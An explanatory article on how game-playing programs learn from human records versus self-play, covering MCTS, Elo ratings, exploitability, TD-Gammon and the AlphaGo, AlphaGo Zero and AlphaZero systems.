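# Human-data imitation versus self-play in superhuman game agents

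## Games, ratings and the two ways to train a player

Programs that play chess, Go, poker and similar games learn from records of human play, from games against themselves, or from a mixture of the two. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two Go programs, and the one that was better at predicting human experts' moves lost to the other. Predicting strong players' moves is a separate skill from beating those players, and training on human games is meant to improve the first while self-play is meant to improve the second. Researchers can compare the two methods unusually well in games, because a game has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

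### Policy, value and search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. On each turn, a program chooses among up to 362 options, one for each point on the grid and one for passing. Its *policy* gives each legal move a probability. Its *value* estimates the expected result from the current position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In modern programs, a neural network, which is a formula with a huge number of adjustable weights, produces both. Training adjusts those weights to bring the outputs closer to a target.

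Suppose the policy gives move A 60%, move B 30% and move C 10%. The program could play A every time or draw a move at random in those proportions. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5, A rises to about 78% and C falls to 2%; at τ = 2, A drops to 47% and C rises to 19%. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays A. Low temperatures usually give stronger play, while high ones give more varied games, which matters a good deal in training.

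*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) adds lookahead. The program simulates many lines of play from the current position, at each step following the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far. The other is a bonus that is large for moves the policy rates highly and shrinks as the search keeps visiting them. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the average for every move in the line. (Older versions judged a position by playing it out to the end with partly random moves, hence the name.) Silver and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The program then chooses a move based on visit counts, because the search visits a move more often when its continuations keep getting good evaluations. This usually selects much stronger moves than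 the policy alone.

### What each method trains on

*Imitation*, also called behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the moves in someone else's games. *Self-play* trains a program on games against current or past copies of itself, using the result of each game as the reward. Some self-play programs start from a policy trained on human games, while others start *tabula rasa*, with random play and only the rules.

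In a hypothetical example, a position with moves A, B and C occurs both in an expert's game and in one of the program's own. The expert plays A. The program's search spends 400 of its 1,600 simulations (25%) on A, 1,120 (70%) on B and 80 (5%) on C.

An imitator's target is 1 for A and 0 for every other move. Its penalty is −ln p(A), where p(A) is the probability its policy gives to A. The penalty is 0.51 at the present 60%, and training lowers it by raising p(A). In self-play as Silver and colleagues set it up, the target is the whole set of search proportions, and the penalty is −Σ π ln p, summed over the moves, where π is a move's share of the search and p is its probability under the policy. This penalty is 1.09 here and is smallest when the policy matches the search proportions, so training lowers A from 60% towards 25% and raises B from 30% towards 70%. After the game ends, self-play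 training also shifts the program's value estimate for this position towards +1 if the side to move went on to win, and towards −1 otherwise.

Human records include results, so imitation and self-play can both learn from who won. Silver and colleagues trained their imitation network to predict the winner as well as the move, but gave errors about the winner only a hundredth of the weight of errors about the move, because networks tend to memorise the outcomes of a fixed set of games. Human records stay the same during training, whereas a self-play program that improves also produces new games, with better search results to learn from.

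The usual score for an imitator is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which its top move is the one the human played. A perfect imitator would choose each move as often as humans do, including blunders. This is the goal of Maia, a chess model that plays like people of a given strength.

### Elo ratings

Move-matching accuracy measures likeness to people. For strength, most research uses the *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and which the World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted in 1970. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

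E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, E is 0.5. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so the stronger player expects 1/1.316, or 0.76. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which amounts to odds of ten to one. A score of 0.76 might mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. (Silver and colleagues print a version with *e* where the 10 should be. That would make a 200-point gap worth only 62%, and the 75% they state for it fits base 10.)

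After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for established top players. A grandmaster who plays someone rated 200 points lower gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested the Elo formula on about 2.1 million games between players rated 2,000 or higher and nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2,900. The formula predicted results fairly well in both sets, though it ignores the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points to the humans and 39 to the programs. When the rating gap was large, human underdogs scored better than the formula predicted, and underdog programs scored worse. A gap of many hundreds of points between two programs is best taken as a rough indication of how one-sided their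 games would be.

A bigger mistake is to compare ratings from different pools of players. The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would not change its predictions. *Chess rating systems*, a help page from the chess server Lichess, says that ratings cannot be compared directly across sites. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, puts Chess.com ratings more than 200 points above FIDE's.

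The same problem affects programs that have mostly played related versions of themselves. Silver and colleagues included matches against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, when computing ratings, because "self-play bias" otherwise made the numbers unrealistically high. According to the University at Buffalo notes, the best chess programs are rated above 3,600, and only 13 people have ever passed 2,800. An 800-point gap would give the program an expected score of 99%. But the program ratings in Berg's data come from games between programs, so that figure is partly a guess about how programs would score against people, whom they rarely play.

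### Equilibrium and exploitability

An Elo rating summarizes results against the opponents a player has faced. A stricter standard, from game theory, is how well a strategy would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

Self-play works best in a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In chess, for example, a win can be scored as +1 and a loss as −1. Games also differ in what the players can see. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives Go as an example of *perfect information*, since both players see the whole board, and Texas Hold'em poker as an example of *hidden information*, since players can't see their opponents' private cards.

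Players are using *equilibrium strategies* when none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, no strategy can guarantee a better result than an equilibrium strategy does. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium can be worse for both players than another outcome. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhang and colleagues use, two prisoners serve two years each if both stay loyal and seven years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so at equilibrium both confess, and each serves five years more than if both had stayed loyal.

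*Exploitability* is how much a specially prepared opponent can gain against a fixed strategy. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25 points a game, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. A player can have a high rating and still be very exploitable if nobody in the pool has found the right reply.

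A *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalises a policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference policy, usually a human one. The program maximises its expected result minus λ × Σ p ln(p/h), where p is its own probability for a move, h is the human probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If people choose between two moves 90% to 10%, the penalty is zero for a program that copies them, 0.51λ for one that splits evenly, and 1.76λ for one that reverses the proportions. With a large λ, the program stays close to human habits and gives up some winning chances to do so.

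### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People call a game program superhuman when they mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

In its weakest sense, "superhuman" means that a program beats the best humans. Silver and colleagues use the word this way, and their example is AlphaGo Master, a Go program that won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017. Those professionals were playing normal Go, so the record doesn't show how the program would do against someone who had spent months looking for a weakness.

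An unbeatable player never gets less than the result that the rules allow a player to guarantee, whoever the opponent is. Its exploitability is therefore zero. Such a player can still lose at Go, because the usual half-point in the scoring rules out draws. One colour must win under perfect play, so even a flawless player would lose with the other colour against an equal. In poker, being unbeatable means not losing on average over many hands, with the seats shared equally.

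Perfect play is a stricter standard than unbeatable play. A perfect player gets the best available result from every position, including positions that arise only after a mistake. A noughts-and-crosses player who always secures a draw is unbeatable, but not perfect if they miss a win after an opponent's blunder. Proving that play is perfect generally means working the game out to its end, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains why that was hopeless for backgammon. Programs could play some simplified endgames perfectly by looking up the answer in a table, but the full game has more than 10^20 positions.

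### Self-play before AlphaGo

The idea of a program that improves by playing itself is nearly as old as computer game-playing. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted terms, such as the balance of pieces. It had little success generalising from experience while it played both sides, so Samuel split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its scoring system. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get it improving again. Samuel tested progress by correlating Alpha's choices with the moves of checkers masters in published games, though he refused to give the program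 standard openings. However, he did supply the 38 terms it could choose from and the instruction that having more pieces is good.

Tesauro came much closer to a clean comparison of the two kinds of training. His earlier backgammon program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games and reached a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon started with random weights and played itself. After each move, it shifted its estimate for the earlier position towards its estimate for the next one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. For example, if it estimated a 55% chance of winning from one position and 60% from the next, it raised the first estimate slightly. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position was about as good as Neurogammon. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed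 features made it far better than any previous program, so its success depended partly on human knowledge.

TD-Gammon version 2.1 lost a 40-game test against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The program also changed how the best humans played. For 30 years experts had played certain opening rolls by slotting, a risky move. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rear checkers instead, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

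Backgammon may have been a lucky choice, because the dice kept pushing the program into new positions. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a self-play program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro suggested adding randomness from outside, for example by choosing moves according to a probability distribution. AlphaGo Zero, the self-play program in the 2017 comparison, did this by setting the temperature to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game.

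Self-play later produced strong programs for chess, Othello, Scrabble and poker, all with some help from human design. Strong Go programs took longer to develop. NeuroGo and RLGO, which learned by self-play, reached only a weak amateur level, according to Silver and colleagues. Programs that used MCTS with handcrafted knowledge of Go reached a strong amateur level.

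## AlphaGo: human games first, self-play second

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with around 250 options at each, which gives roughly 10^360 lines of play, too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduced the search. A network trained on human games selected the moves worth considering, and a network trained on self-play games evaluated positions, so the search didn't have to follow every line to the end. The team later named this version AlphaGo Fan, after Fan Hui, the European champion it beat in October 2015.

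### A policy from human moves

Training began with imitation. The team took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper part of the server's scale. They set aside a million positions for testing and trained a 13-layer neural network on the rest, using all eight rotations and reflections of each board. The network received each position as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. Most grids recorded simple facts about each point, such as the colour of its stone or how many turns ago the stone was played. Two recorded whether a *ladder*, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, would work.

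Like the imitators described earlier, the networks were trained to raise the probability of the move the human chose. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the best network predicted 57.0% of the test moves, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group.

Small differences in accuracy went with large differences in strength. A network that received only the stones and the recent moves scored 54.7%, while one of the same size that received all 48 grids scored 55.4%, but the first won only 30% of its games against the second. The 57.0% network beat the 55.4% network in 69% of games when both played straight from their policies. It won only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search, because it took more than ten times as long as the 55.4% network to evaluate a position. The team used the 55.4% network in the match program.

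### Refining the policy by self-play

The team then made a copy of the imitation policy and trained it to win. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, which the program picked at random so that training wouldn't fit the policy to a single opponent. There was no search in these games. The network drew each move from its own probabilities, and after the game the program changed the network's weights, ρ, according to

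Δρ ∝ Σ z × ∂ ln p(a|s) / ∂ρ,

where the sum runs over the moves the network made, p(a|s) is the probability it gave to its move a in position s, and z is +1 if it won and −1 if it lost. This is a *policy gradient* method. The imitation update has the same form, but with a human's move as a and no z.

Training made every move the network had played slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss, regardless of whether the move was good. This works because good moves appear more often in wins, but the difference only shows over a great many games. On a second run through training, the team reduced this noise a little by subtracting an estimate of the position's value from the game's result z. A win from a position already rated +0.8 then counted as only 0.2, while a loss from there counted as −1.8.

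The training took one day and 1.28 million games. The refined policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy, a gap of about 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move while the policy used no search.

Silver and colleagues compare that 85% with 11% for an earlier network that had learned only from human moves. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), by a computer scientist who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, mistakenly gives the 11% as the score of AlphaGo's own imitation policy, which makes self-play look more powerful than it was. In the team's tournament between programs, AlphaGo's imitation policy won 55% of its games against Pachi, even with Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. The 80% win rate in direct games against the imitation policy is the better measure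 of what self-play added.

### A value network, and why human games weren't enough

The value network had nearly the same design as the policy network, but it output a single number. Training reduced the squared difference between this number and the actual result of a game in which the refined policy played both sides. The ideal target would have been the result under perfect play, but nobody knows it.

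AlphaGo's value network overfitted badly when it was first trained on the complete KGS games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so a 200-move game supplies 200 near-copies of one example. The network can then fit the training data by memorising the winner of each game. Using one position per game would have removed the repetition but left only 160,000 examples.

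With self-play, the team could generate as many separate games as it needed. It made more than 30 million and took one position from each, in the following way:

1. The program picked a move number at random, from 1 to 450.
2. The imitation policy played both sides up to just before that move.
3. The program made one legal move completely at random.
4. The refined policy played both sides to the end of the game.
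5. The program saved the position after the random move, together with the eventual winner.

After a week of training on these examples, the error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so the network was no longer memorising. The gain came from having many independent examples, and human games might have worked as well if there had been 30 million of them. The positions were still fairly similar to those in human games, because the imitation policy had played almost all the moves leading up to them. The refined policy then played out the rest of each game to determine the winner.

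### Fast rollouts and the search

AlphaGo also judged positions by an older method, *rollouts*, which play the game out to the end. The imitation network took about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, too slow to finish thousands of games, so the team trained a much simpler policy on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem. This policy added up weights for small patterns of stones, such as the three-by-three square around a possible move. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but took just 2 microseconds per move, about 1,500 times faster than the network.

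On positions from expert games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts by the refined policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

The search, a form of MCTS, combined all of this. At each step it followed the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, n is how often the search has tried it, T is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant, set to 5. On reaching a new position, the search took the average of the value network's estimate and the result of one fast rollout. If the network gave +0.3 and the rollout ended in a loss, the evaluation was (0.3 − 1)/2, or −0.35.

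AlphaGo was stronger when P came from the imitation policy than when it came from the refined policy, even though the refined policy was the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Suppose the refined policy gives move A 95% and move B 1%, while the imitation policy gives them 50% and 20%. The refined policy plays well without any search if A really is better. But if B is better, a search using the imitation policy would identify it much sooner, because it gives B a bonus 20 times as large. The explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues introduce it with "presumably" and give no win rates for the comparison.

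Self-play did help AlphaGo judge positions. A value network based on the refined policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitation policy's games. The refined policy influenced the moves in AlphaGo's matches only through this value network.

### What each part was worth

The team measured each part's contribution by removing it. All the versions below had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. When the team removed the imitation network from the search, they replaced it with a simpler policy based on local patterns.

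| Source of move probabilities | How it judged positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Imitation network | Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Imitation network | Value network only | 2,177 |
| Local patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Local patterns | Value network only | 1,655 |
| Local patterns | Rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Imitation network | No search | 1,517 |

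The version of AlphaGo that learned only from human games was rated 2,416. That was far ahead of Crazy Stone, the best rival program, at 1,929, but almost 500 points behind Fan Hui, whose rating of 2,908 was used to set the scale. Adding the self-play value network brought AlphaGo roughly level with him, and this full version won 95% of its games against the version without the network.

Search made a bigger difference than self-play in this comparison. The imitation policy alone had a rating of 1,517. Search with rollouts added 899 points, and the value network then added 474. More search also helped when the networks stayed the same. With two seconds per move, raising the number of parallel search threads from 1 to 40 raised AlphaGo's rating from 2,203 to 2,890. A distributed version with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs reached 3,140, but increasing the GPUs to 280 added only 28 points.

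These figures are rough. How much a part adds depends on what else is in the program. The value network added 474 points alongside the imitation network and 620 alongside the local patterns. The ratings also don't always match the direct results. Of the two versions that judged positions in only one way, the rollout version was rated 239 points higher, which implies that it should beat the other about 80% of the time, but it won 61%. This was also a fairly weak form of self-play, in which a policy trained for one day played without search.

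### The match with Fan Hui

Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship three years running. In October 2015 he played the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines and lost all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation. He won two of five informal games, which had much less thinking time. He had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

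AlphaGo had also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone received four handicap stones, which amount to free moves at the start.

Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo played at the level of the strongest human players. Its match against Fan Hui couldn't establish that, because he was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9 dan, and he still won two of their ten games.

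### AlphaGo Lee

The team rebuilt parts of AlphaGo for its next match, against Lee Sedol. In their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues list how this version, AlphaGo Lee, differed from its predecessor. The most important difference was that the value network learned from fast games the full program played against itself, using search, instead of games played by the refined policy alone. The team repeated this process several times. A better value network made AlphaGo stronger, and the results of the stronger program's games were better evidence of which side had been ahead.

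The networks were also larger and trained for longer, and the program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, instead of GPUs. Fan Hui advised the team during the retraining, according to a press report from the match, copied on cur.at.

In later tests with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144. The 595-point gap gives AlphaGo Lee an expected score of 97% against AlphaGo Fan. Because the training method, networks and hardware all changed, the gap doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better self-play. AlphaGo Lee's training still started with human games. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without them, took training on the search's own games much further.

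### Lee Sedol and move 37

AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, in Seoul in March 2016. This was much better evidence of superhuman play than the Fan Hui match, at least in the sense of beating the best humans. However, five games is a small sample, and Lee had little chance to study his opponent.

The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where commentators said no human would have played. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until this move persuaded him it was creative.

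As Dean points out, the estimate came from the imitation policy. It was a prediction of human play, and AlphaGo played the move anyway. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's developers, has argued that the policy alone would never have selected the move and that search found it by comparing what followed from each option. The Chinese news report *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (机器之心, 2026) covers his essay in MIT Technology Review.

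The search formula shows how this can happen. After 10,000 simulations from a position, ignoring AlphaGo's finer adjustments, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.05. A move with a probability of 40% that the search has tried 4,000 times has about the same bonus. The bonus no longer favors the move humans prefer, so the moves' average evaluations decide which one the search tries next. If the unusual move then turns out well, the search keeps returning to it. Human games made AlphaGo slow to consider such a move, but didn't rule it out. A move with a probability of one in a million would need about a hundred times as many simulations to reach the same point, so a program with limited thinking time could still miss a good move because people hardly ever play it.

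Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a program can start from human games and still choose moves that would almost never appear in those games. It is weaker evidence for self-play in particular. The search evaluated the move using both the value network, which was trained on self-play games, and rollouts by a policy trained on human games, and we can't tell from one move which mattered more.

The move may still have been within human ability, despite its estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. Most of the 250 or so legal moves in a typical position are ones that strong players almost never choose, usually because they are bad. The estimate also describes players like those in the training games, and a top professional might have been more likely to find the move. Fan Hui, who was watching, was puzzled at first but said he saw the point of it after about ten seconds.

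By Google's estimate, Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, a white stone wedged between two black ones, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It won him the game. AlphaGo played so badly afterwards that the team cancelled the next day's sightseeing to look for a bug. They found none, and Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told IT Brew that the only bug had been the ingenuity of Lee's move (*where does alphago go now*, 2025).

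## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. It started from random play, and after three days of self-play it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Its policy learned from its own search throughout training, whereas AlphaGo's policy had learned from people and then, for one day, from the results of games played without search. A more general version, AlphaZero, then learned chess and shogi in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go.

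### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero used one network where AlphaGo had used two. The network received the last eight board positions and the colour to play, and it output a probability for each move together with a value. Training repeated these steps:

1. From each position in a game, the program ran 1,600 simulations of MCTS, guided by the best network so far.
2. It drew the first 30 moves from the visit proportions (a temperature of 1) and after that always played the most visited move.
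3. When the game ended, the program applied the rules to find the winner. For every position it saved the search's visit proportions, π, and the result for the side to move, z.
4. In parallel, training adjusted the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
5. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55%, it took over the job of producing games.

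At each step of a simulation, the search followed the move with the highest

Q + c_puct × P × √ΣN / (1 + N).

This is AlphaGo's rule, called PUCT. N is now the number of visits to a move, ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves, and c_puct is the constant that controls how widely the search explores. AlphaGo Zero used no rollouts and relied on the network's value estimate alone.

To make the search consider unlikely moves more often, the program replaced a quarter of P with random noise in the position where each search began. Most of the noise went to a few moves at a time, so a move that the network rated at 1 in 10,000 could temporarily have a probability of several per cent.

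Training lowered the loss

l = (z − v)² − π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate, v. The second is the penalty described earlier for a policy, p, that differs from the search proportions. This term is a form of *distillation*, because it trains the network to immediately give the answer that the search took 1,600 simulations to reach. The third is the sum of the squared network weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant, c, set to 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes memorising harder.

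### How search corrects the network

Suppose a position has two moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume c_puct is 1, every line after A is worth +0.1, and every line after B is worth +0.5. An untried move has a Q of 0.

The first five simulations go to A. Before the sixth, A's score is 0.1 + 0.8 × √5/6, or 0.40, and B's is 0.2 × √5, or 0.45, so the search tries B. B's average is now 0.5, which raises its score to 0.74, against 0.43 for A. After 1,600 simulations, about 78 (5%) have gone to A and 1,522 (95%) to B.

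These proportions become the network's target. The second term of the loss is 1.54 with the policy at 80% and 20%, and would be 0.19 if the policy matched the search. If training moves the policy to 40% and 60%, the next search from this position will run only about 38 simulations on A, leaving more for the lines after B. The policy will also have improved in other positions, including those further down the tree, so the search will waste fewer simulations there too.

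The value estimates that guide the search may be wrong. If the program plays B and loses, the outcome z is −1, and an estimate of +0.5 has a squared error of 2.25. Training then lowers the estimates along that line of play, so B scores lower in later searches. In self-play the opponent is the same network, so this correction depends on that network finding the right reply.

A randomly initialized network's estimates are uninformative, so the first useful information must come from the rules. Even a game of random moves has a winner, and any simulation that reaches the end of the game receives its true score. The network can probably learn to evaluate late positions first, then earlier ones as its searches reach positions it can already evaluate.

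### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, the online server that had supplied AlphaGo's training games. This network predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games held back for testing, the best result reported at the time. When both networks played with search, the human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours of training.

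On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, predicted 49.0%, and a larger, stronger version that trained for 40 days predicted 51.3%.

Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, but their table shows the opposite. The mean squared error was 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. Calling every game even would give an error of 0.25. Self-play seems to have trained the program to predict the winners of human games better than training on human games did.

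This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods in Go, but it keeps little fixed apart from the network design. The imitator learned single moves from mostly amateur games, while AlphaGo Zero learned the share of its search that went to each move, using 4.9 million games of its own. The comparison shows that the self-play method as a whole beats imitating amateurs, but not how much of the gain came from the search, the fresh games or the game results. Unlike AlphaGo Master, the imitator also wasn't improved by self-play afterwards.

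### The 100–0 match, the longer run and AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee's rating after 36 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Much of that difference came from a better network. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games, so that only the design varied. Switching to a residual design, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value in one network added about another 600. The new design also improved imitation, raising accuracy at predicting human moves on KGS from 55.9% to 60.4%. AlphaGo Lee would have been far stronger with the new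 network, even if it had still learned from human games, so the 100–0 result greatly overstates what AlphaGo Zero gained by doing without them.

The team then started again from random play with a network twice as deep. This run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. A tournament with five seconds per move gave the following ratings.

| Program | Training began with | Match hardware | Elo |
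|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | Random play | – | 3,055 |

Search during play raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points. Without search, its network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan with search. That is still remarkable for a program that looks no moves ahead, but the network had learned its policy by imitating the results of searches during training.

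AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, is a much better comparison than AlphaGo Lee. It used the same kind of network and the same self-play training and search methods as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started with human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a match with two hours per player.

AlphaGo Zero's win over Master shows that a program trained without human games can be stronger than one trained with them. The result is often taken to mean that human games hold a program back, and Silver and Hassabis say that AlphaGo Zero was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But Master also used AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs and rollouts, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games. A fair test would give two otherwise identical programs different starting points and the same amount of self-play.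 Master's record also shows that a program that starts from human games can surpass the best humans if it goes on to train by self-play.

### What "no human knowledge" left in

AlphaGo Zero did without human games and human ideas about strategy, but its developers still supplied a good deal:

- The program had the complete rules, including the legal moves in each position and a way to score finished games. It could therefore simulate the result of any line exactly.
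- The network's design matched the grid of the board and came from research on recognising images.
- As with AlphaGo, the team used the board's symmetry to make eight training examples from each position. The search also turned or reflected positions at random before evaluating them.
- The team tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run.
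- Games stopped after 722 moves.

The team removed a restriction found in all earlier Go programs, a ban on filling in one's own *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn from self-play that such moves, which beginners learn very early to avoid, usually lose.

Exact rules matter most in this list, and the symmetry turned out to be unnecessary. The search and the reward both depend on exact rules, which board games have but most human activities don't.

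### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which had less built in than its predecessor. It used one method for Go, chess and shogi and trained a separate network for each. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board. It has about 10^71 possible positions, compared with 10^47 for chess, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

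AlphaZero estimated the average result instead of the chance of winning, since chess and shogi allow draws. It did not use board symmetry, because pawns move only forward. It also dropped the 400-game test and always generated games with its newest network. The settings were the same for all three games, except for the learning-rate schedule and the amount of noise in the search, which depended on the usual number of legal moves.

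AlphaZero later won 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, even though AlphaGo Zero had used symmetry to get eight times as many training examples from each game.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on positions from 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi, using 800 simulations per move. It passed Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours, and the shogi champion Elmo after two. These times are short because 5,000 TPUs were playing games at once, and a single TPU would need more than two years to do the same four hours of work.

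Chess programs had been stronger than people since the late 1990s. AlphaZero was important because it replaced the human knowledge in those programs with what it learned from self-play. Stockfish scored positions using features that people had designed, such as king safety and pawn structure. It chose moves with alpha-beta search, which looks for the best line for both sides and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000.

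Before AlphaZero, MCTS had been much weaker than alpha-beta search at chess. Silver and colleagues suggest that it worked for AlphaZero because it averages many evaluations, so the neural network's errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search picks out extreme evaluations, so a single position that the network misjudges badly can decide the move.

### The dispute over the Stockfish matches

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. The version that played had trained for nine hours, and AlphaZero had passed Stockfish's rating after four. Doggers wrote in *AlphaZero Chess*, on Chess.com, that the result had shocked the chess world, but mistakenly said it came "after just four hours of self-training".

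Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match conditions. He called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement to Chess.com, which Pineta reposted on a Lichess forum as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Each program had exactly one minute per move, but Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it recognise critical moments and spend longer on them. chess24 also lists complaints that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed and ran on an unusual number of processor cores.

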